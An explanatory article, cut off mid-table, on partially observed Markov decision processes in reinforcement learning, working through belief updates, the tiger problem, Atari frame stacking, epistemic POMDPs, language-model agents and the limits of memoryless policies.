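# Partially observed Markov decision processes in deep reinforcement learning, and what they mean for safety analysis

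## What is a partially observed Markov decision process?

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), often called "partially observable", is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions without seeing everything that affects what happens next. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a simpler model in which the agent does see all of this. Operations researchers worked with POMDPs for decades before computer scientists took them up. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) lists machine maintenance, quality control and internal auditing among the applications. Artificial intelligence researchers now use both models to describe agents that learn. Safety researchers prove results about such agents in one model or the other, and a result proved for MDPs may not hold for POMDPs.

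*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its movements are unreliable. Sometimes it fails to move forward when it tries to, and sometimes it overshoots. Its sensors are also unreliable and may mistake a corridor for a corner. After some wandering, the evidence may show that the robot is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, but not which. The best next move might then be to continue towards the goal, or to go and read a sign on the wall.

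### The fully observed case

Reinforcement learning is the problem of learning behaviour by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives some indication of the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that the long-run total of reward tends to rise. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the choice of action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent is told how much reward its action brought, but not which action would have been best in the long term. The reward may also arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

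The MDP puts this setting into mathematical form. It has five parts:

- a set S of states, where a state is everything about the environment at one moment that bears on what happens next;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s;
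- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now adds about 1.2 to this sum. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra also interpret γ as the chance that the run continues after each step, in which case the objective equals the expected total reward without discounting.

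What makes the process "Markov" is a condition on the states. Once we know the present state and action, nothing further about the past helps to predict the next state:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The same holds for the expected reward. Whether the condition holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. A rolling cart's position alone does not satisfy it, because where the cart goes next also depends on its speed. A state that includes both position and speed comes much closer to satisfying it.

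A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In an MDP, the policy can ignore everything except the current state. If rewards are discounted and the problem has no fixed end, there is always a deterministic policy of this kind that is optimal from every starting state. The agent always knows its current state, though it may be very unsure what its actions will lead to.

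### Adding observations

A POMDP keeps all five parts and adds a set Ω of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o after it takes action a and the environment lands in state s′. The environment still has a state that obeys the Markov property, but the agent now receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. If the observation always determines the state, the model reduces to an MDP. This assumption is called full observability. Monahan borrows the image of a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad for an MDP, and adds fog over the pond for a POMDP.

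The definition has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a strength of the approach, because almost anything an agent does both affects its situation and gives it information. For example, stopping to ask the way gives a robot information but also takes time, and a robot that drives forward into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

Since one observation may not settle the state, earlier ones become useful, and the agent's policy can now depend on its whole history, the sequence of observations and actions up to now:

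hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

If the agent also receives rewards while acting, they can reveal information about the hidden state, so a history that omits them may be incomplete. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) therefore explicitly includes past costs (rewards with the sign reversed) in the history. Treating the reward as part of the observation has the same effect.

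The history grows at every step, so it cannot serve as a state of fixed size. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*, describe this as the main difficulty of partially observed problems. The standard remedy is to replace the history with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. We write b(s) for the probability that the belief b assigns to state s.

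The agent keeps a whole distribution, although the single most probable state would be much easier to store, because the distribution also records how likely that state is. A robot that stored only "fourth floor" would have the same memory whether the evidence was overwhelming or nearly even, so its policy could not send it to look for a landmark only when the evidence was nearly even. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that, given the belief, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the estimate of the current state or raise the reward the agent can expect.

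### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. We want the new belief b′(s′) for each state s′, that is, the probability of s′ given o, a and b. Bayes' rule turns this around:

b′(s′) = Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The model supplies every term on the right. Given the new state and the action, the old belief has no further bearing on the observation, so Pr(o | s′, a, b) is simply O(s′, a, o). The term Pr(s′ | a, b) is a prediction, made before the observation comes in. The environment was in some state s with probability b(s), and from there the action leads to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), so we add up T(s, a, s′) b(s) over all s. The denominator is the numerator summed over every possible s′, and it scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. Putting the pieces together:

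b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

To update its belief, the agent predicts how likely each next state is, weights each probability by how well that state fits the new observation, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The formula uses the previous belief, the last action and the newest observation, so the agent can discard earlier actions and observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the agent recognises it on arrival. The other three look identical. The agent can try to go east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent in the opposite direction. If a wall blocks the movement, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three non-goal squares, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

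The agent goes east. The prediction step gives (0.067, 0.3, 0.333, 0.3). The first entry is 0.067 because the agent can be on square 1 only if it started on square 1 or 2 and the move failed, and each of those cases has probability 0.333 × 0.1. The agent then doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent has received the same uninformative-looking observation twice and has gone from knowing almost nothing to a fairly strong estimate that it is at the eastern end. The observations support that estimate only when combined with the record of the agent's actions.

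### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same researchers. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent may also listen for the tiger, which gives −1. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the other door with probability 0.15. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

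There are two states, so the belief can be described by the probability p that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). With no information, p is 0.5 and the expected reward is −45, so listening, which has a reward of −1, is better than guessing.

Say the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and the update is

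p′ = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

At 0.85 the right-hand door is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. The agent is probably right about where the tiger is and should still leave the door shut. A second growl on the left gives

p′ = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

and the door is now worth about 6.7. Had the second growl come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. Only the lead of one side over the other counts:

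| Growls on the left minus growls on the right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

The best policy depends on how much time is left. On its last step, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Below that, opening a door has a lower expected reward than the −1 for listening, even though the agent can no longer use what it hears. With two steps left, it should listen whatever its belief, because opening a door would wipe out its information, and the best it could then do on the last step is listen. Kaelbling and colleagues find that when the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the agent should listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then open the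 door on the other side.

If the agent waits for a lead of two growls before opening a door, it listens about 2.7 times per round on average. It nets about 4 per round after subtracting the penalty for listening, while an agent that could see the tiger would make 10. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the net to about 5.2, but rounds would take longer, and reward per step would fall from about 1.08 to 0.98. The best lead depends on the numbers in the problem. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five growls to reach a belief of about 0.96, close to what a lead of two gave before. An earlier paper by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, also varied how dangerous the tiger was. As the danger fell, the best strategy became listening once, and eventually not listening at all.

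### The belief as a state

Although the agent in the tiger problem never knows where the tiger is, it always knows its own belief. The belief behaves like the state of an MDP, because the probabilities of its next value depend only on its current value and the agent's action, not on how it reached that value. At 0.5, listening moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. At 0.85, listening moves it to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Opening a door resets it to 0.5.

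In general, a POMDP can be turned into a fully observed MDP, called the belief MDP, by treating beliefs as the states and keeping the same actions. For a given action, the probability of moving from belief b to belief b′ is the total probability of the observations that would turn b into b′ under the update rule. The reward is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the belief: ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). An optimal policy for the belief MDP, run with the correct belief update, is optimal for the original problem. However, the belief MDP has a continuous state space. Even with only two hidden states, the possible beliefs form an interval. This is a large part of why POMDPs are hard to solve.

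Control theorists found this reduction first. Monahan credits Drake with the earliest explicit POMDP model. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, proved that the problem with incomplete information is equivalent to one with complete information whose states are probability distributions. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, notes that in Åström's version, actions did not affect the observations, so it had no direct counterpart to the choice to listen. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought the method from operations research into artificial intelligence in 1994.

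Cassandra and colleagues argue that an agent in a belief MDP cannot gain reward by fooling itself, even though the reward function appears to reward it for merely believing that it is in a good state. The agent does not choose its belief, because the update rule computes it from the agent's actual actions and observations. Their argument is right, but it depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook.

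One condition is that the agent has a correct model, meaning the true transition probabilities, the true observation function and a correct starting belief. Monahan states that a POMDP takes all of these as known and leaves only the current state uncertain. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with agents that start without such a model. The other condition is that the agent carries out the update exactly. Outside a few special cases this is intractable, according to *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024), and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network's memory usually has to stand in for the belief. Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues derive a bound that ties the error in the agent's estimate of long-run reward to the error in its belief, so an approximate belief need not make that estimate useless. The summary also doesn't have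 to be a probability distribution. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* proves the same reduction for any summary of the history that predicts its own next value and the expected cost as well as the full history would.

An agent with a wrong model can update its belief correctly and still choose badly. In the tiger problem, suppose the agent assumes that listening is 85% reliable when it is actually 65% reliable. After hearing two growls on the left, the agent updates its belief that the tiger is there to 0.97 and opens the right-hand door. The true probability that the tiger is on the left is only about 0.78, so the expected reward for opening that door is −14.7, not the 6.7 the agent calculated.

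## Why are deep reinforcement-learning agents usually modelled as POMDPs?

A deep reinforcement-learning agent typically receives a screen image, a set of sensor readings or a passage of text, which rarely contains everything that affects what happens next. Even so, introductions to the field tend to begin with the MDP. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first describes a loop in which the environment gives the agent its state, then adds that agents in real systems often do not observe the full state and may need memory. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses the POMDP from the outset because agents typically lack full access to the state. The missing information varies considerably from case to case, as does the agent's ability to compensate for it.

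### Atari screens

Some of the earliest results in deep reinforcement learning came from Atari 2600 games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven of them. The network received the screen image and the changes in score, but had no access to the internal memory of the emulator running the game. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the task as partially observed because nobody can fully understand the current situation from the current screen alone.

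In this case, the state is exactly the console's 128 bytes of memory, according to *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015). The screen has about 230 times as many bits (210 × 160 pixels in 128 possible colours), but it leaves out variables that the memory contains. In Pong, a single screen shows where the ball and the paddles are, but not which way the ball is moving, so a ball coming towards the agent's paddle can look identical to one going away from it. This is state aliasing, where two or more states give the same observation. The best paddle movement may differ between the two states, but an agent that sees only one screen has to treat them alike.

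Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by giving the network the last four screens at once, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. This is called frame stacking. If the ball was at column 76 one screen ago and is at column 80 now, it is moving right at four columns per screen. Hutter (2014) notes more generally in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that classical physics is approximately "2nd-order Markov", meaning that an object's two most recent positions predict its motion about as well as its position and speed would.

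Hausknecht and Stone looked through 49 Atari games from a later study and could not identify one that was still partially observed given four screens. This does not prove that there were none, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) says only that stacking screens reduces partial observability. The emulator also partly determined which games were in the set. It did not support Atari's Blackjack, where four screens would not have been enough because the game hides the dealer's cards.

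Hausknecht and Stone had to create a partially observed game to test a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. In their version of Pong, the whole screen goes blank with probability one half at each step. An agent given four stacked screens would see fewer than two usable pictures about 31% of the time (5/16), and could not then work out the ball's speed from them. The rules of Pong stay the same, so whether the agent faces an MDP or a POMDP depends on the input its designers give it.

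### Robots, patients and opponents

Frame stacking works in Pong because the missing variable can be inferred from recent frames. Other hidden variables are harder to infer this way. Echchahed and Castro give the example of robots, whose sensors may not pick up every relevant factor at a given moment. If a robot arm has to move a closed box, for instance, its camera won't show how heavy the box is, however many pictures it takes while the arm stays still. The robot can find out by lifting the box, but it might drop it.

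The gap between what an agent observes and the state of its environment is wider when the environment includes people. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses phone apps that decide when to send someone a health prompt. The app may know the person's heart rate and how stressed they say they are, but these are only rough signs of whether a prompt would help at that moment. Experimenting is also risky, because people who receive badly judged prompts may delete the app. Gazi and colleagues point out that partial observability can make an environment's rules seem to change over time when they do not. For example, a user who answered prompts last week but ignores them this week may be busier at work, which the app cannot observe.

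The rules of some games hide information. No sequence of earlier screens shows the dealer's face-down card in blackjack, so a player can at best assign a probability to each possible card and update it as other cards appear. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trains agents on two partially observed two-player games, a laser-tag game and a car race. Opponents may also introduce hidden state when everything on the board is visible. Hutter counts chess against a static opponent as an MDP. If the opponent switches between strategies, the current strategy affects what happens next, but the board does not show it.

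### Not knowing which environment it is

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that an agent can face a POMDP even when each observation determines the state. Its main example is a guessing game. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture.

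The picture determines the label, so this is an MDP, and the optimal policy gives the right label on the first guess. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, the type of agent that Mnih and colleagues had used on Atari, on a limited set of pictures. It learned to give one fixed label for each picture, which was right for the training pictures but sometimes wrong for new ones. When the label was wrong, the agent repeated it at every later step, because its policy uses only the current picture and the picture does not change.

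Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two variants. One guesses at random after its first mistake, and the other works by elimination, trying labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones. Adding a memory to the network would not be enough to fix this, because once an agent has mastered the training pictures, its reward no longer depends on what it would do after a mistake. Training therefore does not favour elimination over any other strategy.

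A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that, after training, the evidence about a new picture supports "coat" with probability 0.6, "pullover" with 0.3 and "shirt" with 0.1. A memoryless policy that names the right label with probability q at each step makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average. Leaving out discounting, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Needs memory | Expected wrong guesses |
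|---|---|---|
| Always guess "coat" | No | Infinite (40% of episodes never end) |
| Guess at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | No | 2 |
| Guess at random with probabilities 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 | No | 1.68 |
| Eliminate labels in order of likelihood | Yes | 0.5 |

The third row is the best a memoryless policy can do. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best such policy, which chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability and so gives unlikely labels more weight than their probabilities alone would.

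The researchers call the underlying model the *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability, given D, that the true environment is the MDP M. At the start of each episode, one M is drawn from this distribution and stays fixed until the episode ends. The hidden state is the pair (M, s), and the observation is s alone. The agent therefore sees the full state of its environment but doesn't know which environment it is in. In the guessing game, each M is a different way of labelling pictures that agrees with all the training examples. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time if the prior used to compute P(M | D) is correct.

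The best policy for such a problem need not be the best in any single environment. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which always works in the zoos it trained on because it has learned those maps perfectly, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. Reading the map is therefore better in each training zoo, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

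Computing P(M | D) is infeasible for environments as complex as video games, so the 2021 paper offers an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalises each for departing from a combined policy, and then uses the combined policy. The tests used Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. The researchers call it a crude approximation. The combined policy also has no memory, so it cannot use a process of elimination.

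Later researchers applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself, and is uncertain about whatever the dataset does not cover. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) takes this approach, and notes that the epistemic POMDP is a kind of Bayes-adaptive MDP, an older family of models, and differs from the rest mainly in its focus on performance at test time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with two slot machines. The dataset covers only one, which pays out half the time. Most offline methods penalise actions that the data do not cover, and if the penalty is large enough, the agent stays with the known machine even when the other is better. An agent trained on the whole range of possible payouts tries the unknown machine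 briefly and then keeps to the better one, losing only a little if the unknown machine turns out to be worse.

Ni and colleagues built a method on this principle and tested it on 33 more realistic datasets. It roughly matched the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven of the datasets. It did best where the data were poor, as the slot-machine example suggests. Training agents with long-term memory was one of three obstacles they had to overcome, along with inflated estimates of future reward and errors that build up when a learned model predicts many steps ahead.

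*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to language models that reason step by step. If four candidate answers are equally likely to be correct, a policy that cannot react to feedback finds the right one a quarter of the time, while a policy that rules out failed candidates always finds it. Each further level of branching doubles the number of candidates, so the advantage grows exponentially. The proof relies on the model receiving a reward indicating whether each candidate was right. On a real mathematics problem at test time, the model gets no such reward and must rely on what it learned in training. The resulting method still beat standard training on several mathematics benchmarks, using up to 50% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model generates).

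It is less clear how much of the failure seen in practice comes from this kind of uncertainty. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) briefly trained agents on eight Procgen games and ran each agent in two ways, sampling actions from its probabilities or always taking the most probable action. On new levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.93, random actions scored 1.17, and always taking the most probable action scored 0.60. Keshari suggests that without sampling, the agent may keep repeating a failing course of action, much like the agent in the guessing game, but does not isolate the cause.

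Other results from the same experiment make this kind of explanation harder to accept. In Fruitbot, the deterministic policy did better than sampling. In Miner, it did badly even on the levels the agent had trained on, scoring about 1.2 against about 7.5 for sampling, so unfamiliar levels cannot be the whole explanation. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues still holds, but a deterministic policy that gets stuck may simply be badly trained.

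### Language-model agents

Much like the robot, a language model that uses tools observes only part of its environment. A coding agent sees the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, but not the rest of the file system. A shopping agent sees one web page at a time. Neither can see what its user wants, or whether the user is real or part of a test.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, use the two models to mark a change in how developers train language models. In the older style of training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. The survey describes this as a "degenerate" MDP with a single step. When the model acts over many turns, the survey uses a POMDP:

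| | Single-turn training | Multi-turn agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The full state of the world, sₜ |
| What the model sees | The prompt | An observation, oₜ = O(sₜ) |
| Actions | Text | Text, and structured actions such as tool calls |
| What happens next | The episode ends | The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ |
| Reward | One score for the response, r(a) | A reward for completing the task, possibly smaller ones for progress, otherwise 0 |
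| Objective | Expected score, E[r(a)] | Expected discounted total, E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] |

The survey separates text from other actions on the grounds that text does not directly alter the state of the environment. This distinction works for a model's private notes, but less well for messages. If the user is part of the environment, a message that persuades the user to delete a file changes the state about as effectively as a delete command.

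A prompt doesn't contain everything the model needs to know, because two people can send the same prompt and want different things. If the model gives only one response and observes nothing further, the best it can do is pick the response with the highest average reward across the people who might have sent that prompt. This average can serve as the reward function of a one-step MDP. Hidden state makes a practical difference once the model can ask a question, read the reply and act on it.

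*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the model. The hidden state determines only the probability of each observation, and the agent chooses its action from π(aₜ | hₜ), using the whole history hₜ, whereas in the survey the choice depends on the current observation. The paper's example is WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent observes the current page and the shopping instructions, and its action is a piece of text, such as a search query or a click on "buy now". The environment then returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. An agent that forgot earlier pages could not compare the current product with one it saw three pages ago.

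### Counting the history as the state

There is a reasonable case that the difference between MDPs and POMDPs matters little. Gazi and colleagues observe that we can always define the state as the entire history so far, and that this state always has the Markov property. This is because the next state is the old history plus one more action and observation, and its probability depends only on the old history and the action.

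From the beginning, deep reinforcement learning has turned partially observed problems into MDPs by treating the history as the state. Mnih and colleagues describe Atari as partially observed, then treat each complete sequence of screens and actions as a distinct state. This gives them a large but finite MDP, to which they can apply standard methods. The approach seems even more natural for language models, because their input is often the history itself, the text so far. The view that calling something a POMDP is a modelling choice rather than a discovery about the environment is largely right.

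Using the full history as the state makes learning difficult. In a small MDP, an agent can learn what an action leads to by returning to the same state many times and counting the outcomes. Within one continuous run, a history never recurs, because each one is longer than the last. Hutter notes that this rules out any learning method based on how often the agent visits each state. Restarting the environment helps only a little, because with 4 actions and 10 possible observations, there are about 10³² different ways for the first 20 steps to go. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes the full history as always sufficient but not very useful, because an environment described in terms of whole histories is hard or impossible to learn.

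In practice, the agent needs a function that maps many histories to the same, smaller state. Stacking the last four Atari screens is one such function, and computing the belief is another. After ten growls in the tiger problem, there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible beliefs. Hutter proves that the smaller states need not have the Markov property. If all histories that map to the same state give each action the same value in the original problem, then solving a suitably constructed MDP on those states also solves the original problem. This may partly explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well on problems that aren't MDPs.

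Redefining the state as the agent's history gives the agent no new information. In the tiger problem, an agent whose state is its history gets no more reward than before, because it knows its whole past but is still unsure what is behind the doors. A theorem about MDPs, applied to this redefined problem, therefore gives a conclusion about histories, not about the world. A theorem that assumes the agent can return to a state it has left does not apply, since the agent can never return to an earlier history.

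## How does hidden state change which policy is best?

In a finite MDP with discounted reward and no fixed end, some optimal policy is deterministic, uses only the current state and never changes over time. Randomising can't help, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which is never higher than the best of them. Memory can't help, because once the agent knows the state, the past adds nothing to its predictions. Changing the policy over time can't help either, because the agent faces the same endless discounted future whenever it returns to a given state. With a fixed number of steps, that future gets shorter, so the best policy may change near the end, as it does in the tiger problem.

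An agent that can't see the state and acts on its current observation alone loses all of these guarantees.

### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with a two-state example. The states, X and Y, give the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. The right action is A in X and B in Y. It earns +1 and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

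Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts in X. An agent that sees the state is right every time and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one observation to respond to, so it must always choose A or always choose B. If it always chooses A, it earns +1 once and is then stuck in Y, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If it always chooses B, it never leaves X and gets −10. A fair coin is right half the time and gets 0. (A coin weighted about 53% towards A would get 0.03, because the agent starts where A is right.)

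An agent that remembers its last action can do much better. A correct action moves it to the other state, and a wrong action leaves it in the same state. In both cases, the correct next action is the one it didn't just take, so it should switch actions at every step.

| Policy | What it uses | Total from X | Total from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action every time | The state | 10 | 10 |
| Always A | Nothing | −8 | −10 |
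| Fair coin | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | The last action | 10 | 8 |

Even an agent that doesn't know where it started loses at most one step. Action A leaves it in Y whether A was right or wrong, so after one action the agent knows its state without a useful observation.

We can make the gaps in the table as large as we like by scaling up the rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to hope that methods designed for MDPs will degrade gracefully as more of the state is hidden. This is a worst-case result, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* observes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observed problems.

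Hidden state can also make it unclear what "best" means. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state at once. Singh and colleagues describe a problem in which two distinguishable starting points lead to two states that look alike. Action A gives a reward of 100 in one of these states and −100 in the other, and action B does the reverse. If a memoryless policy chooses A more often, the expected reward rises from one starting point and falls from the other, so which memoryless policy is best depends on how much each starting point counts. An agent that remembered its starting point would not face this conflict. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by their average reward per step instead, which does not depend on the starting point in the class of problems they study.

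### Actions that bring information

In an MDP with a known model, an action matters only for its reward and the state it leads to. The information an action reveals about the hidden state also matters in a POMDP. For example, the only reason to listen in the tiger problem is to learn which door the tiger is behind.

The value of information depends on how much time remains to use it. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to calculate this for slot machines with unknown payout rates. If every rate is equally likely at the start, then after n pulls and w wins, the estimated chance of winning on the next pull is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose one machine is known to pay out 1 coin 55% of the time and another has never been tried, so its estimate is 50%. With one pull left, the agent should choose the known machine. With two pulls left, it should try the new one. If it wins, the estimate rises to 2/3 and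 it stays. If it loses, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it goes back to the known machine. The expected total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

whereas two pulls on the known machine give 1.10. The difference is small here, but a longer game leaves more pulls on which to use what the agent has learned. For discounted reward, Gittins found a way to compute one number for each machine that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. Always choosing the machine with the highest number is optimal.

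This affects what we can infer from an agent's behaviour. Someone who modelled the slot-machine player as an agent in an MDP would see it choose the machine with the lower expected payout and might wrongly conclude that it was making a mistake or that it liked that machine.

### What an observation is worth

In an MDP, once we fix how the agent will act from now on, the value of taking A in state X doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but the value of taking A after a given *observation* can. In the two-state example, an agent that has been repeating A is stuck in Y, where B would be better, while an agent that has been repeating B is stuck in X, where A would earn +1.

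This is a problem for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience and then recommends the action with the highest estimate. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives conditions under which Q-learning still converges when the agent acts on a limited memory, but the values it converges to depend on the policy that collected the experience.

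We can apply their formula to the two states. Suppose the agent collects experience by choosing A 25% of the time and B 75%. It then spends 75% of its time in X, so the average reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Q-learning produces the policy of always choosing A and estimates its value at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, but its true value starting from X is −8. If the agent had chosen A 75% of the time instead, Q-learning would have produced the policy of always choosing B.

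Hidden state also complicates the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. One way to estimate the value of an observation, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to average the total reward that followed it over many runs. Another, called bootstrapping, is to add the next reward to the current estimate for the next observation. Bootstrapping relies on the Markov assumption because it treats the next observation as containing everything relevant to the future. In an MDP, the two methods converge to the same values.

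Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, illustrate the difference with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability and walks down a corridor whose squares all look alike. At the junction, it can go up or down. The goal is up if the first square was blue and down if it was red. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the other arm is worth 0, there is no discounting, and a memoryless policy goes up with probability 2/3. The two methods then give these values:

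| Observation | Averaging full returns | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red start | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Averaging gives the correct values, but bootstrapping removes the advantage of starting on blue. It computes the value of the blue square from the value of the corridor, which comes from runs that started on either colour. Singh and colleagues described the same kind of error in 1994.

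Allen and colleagues turn this disagreement into a test for hidden state. They use a family of estimates called TD(λ), which combines predictions that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, giving the n-step prediction a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Setting λ = 0 gives pure bootstrapping, and λ = 1 gives the average of full returns. The *λ-discrepancy* of a policy π is the size of the difference between the action values obtained with two settings of λ:

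Λ = ‖Q_π^λ₁ − Q_π^λ₂‖

The discrepancy is zero for every policy if the observation determines the state. Allen and colleagues also prove that if even one memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy, then almost all of them do. An agent can therefore test for hidden state with nearly any policy, without knowing what the hidden states are.

The discrepancy can be zero even when some of the state is hidden. In Parity Check, the agent sees two colours, one after the other, and must then go up if they belong to the same colour family and down if they don't. Neither colour alone gives any information about the right choice, so both methods assign every observation a value of 0, whatever the policy, even though the agent needs memory to do well. Giving the agent a single bit of memory with random update rules almost always produces a discrepancy.

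Recurrent agents trained to keep the discrepancy small did better than ordinary recurrent agents on all four large test problems. In the hardest version of RockSample, where the agent has to remember which rocks it has sampled, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

### Counting histories

A deterministic memoryless policy for a problem with 10 observations and 4 actions is a table with ten entries, and there are about a million such tables (4¹⁰). A policy that can use the whole history needs an entry for every history. There are 10 possible histories before the first action. Each further step multiplies the number by 40, because the agent takes one of 4 actions and receives one of 10 observations:

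| Actions taken so far | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 |
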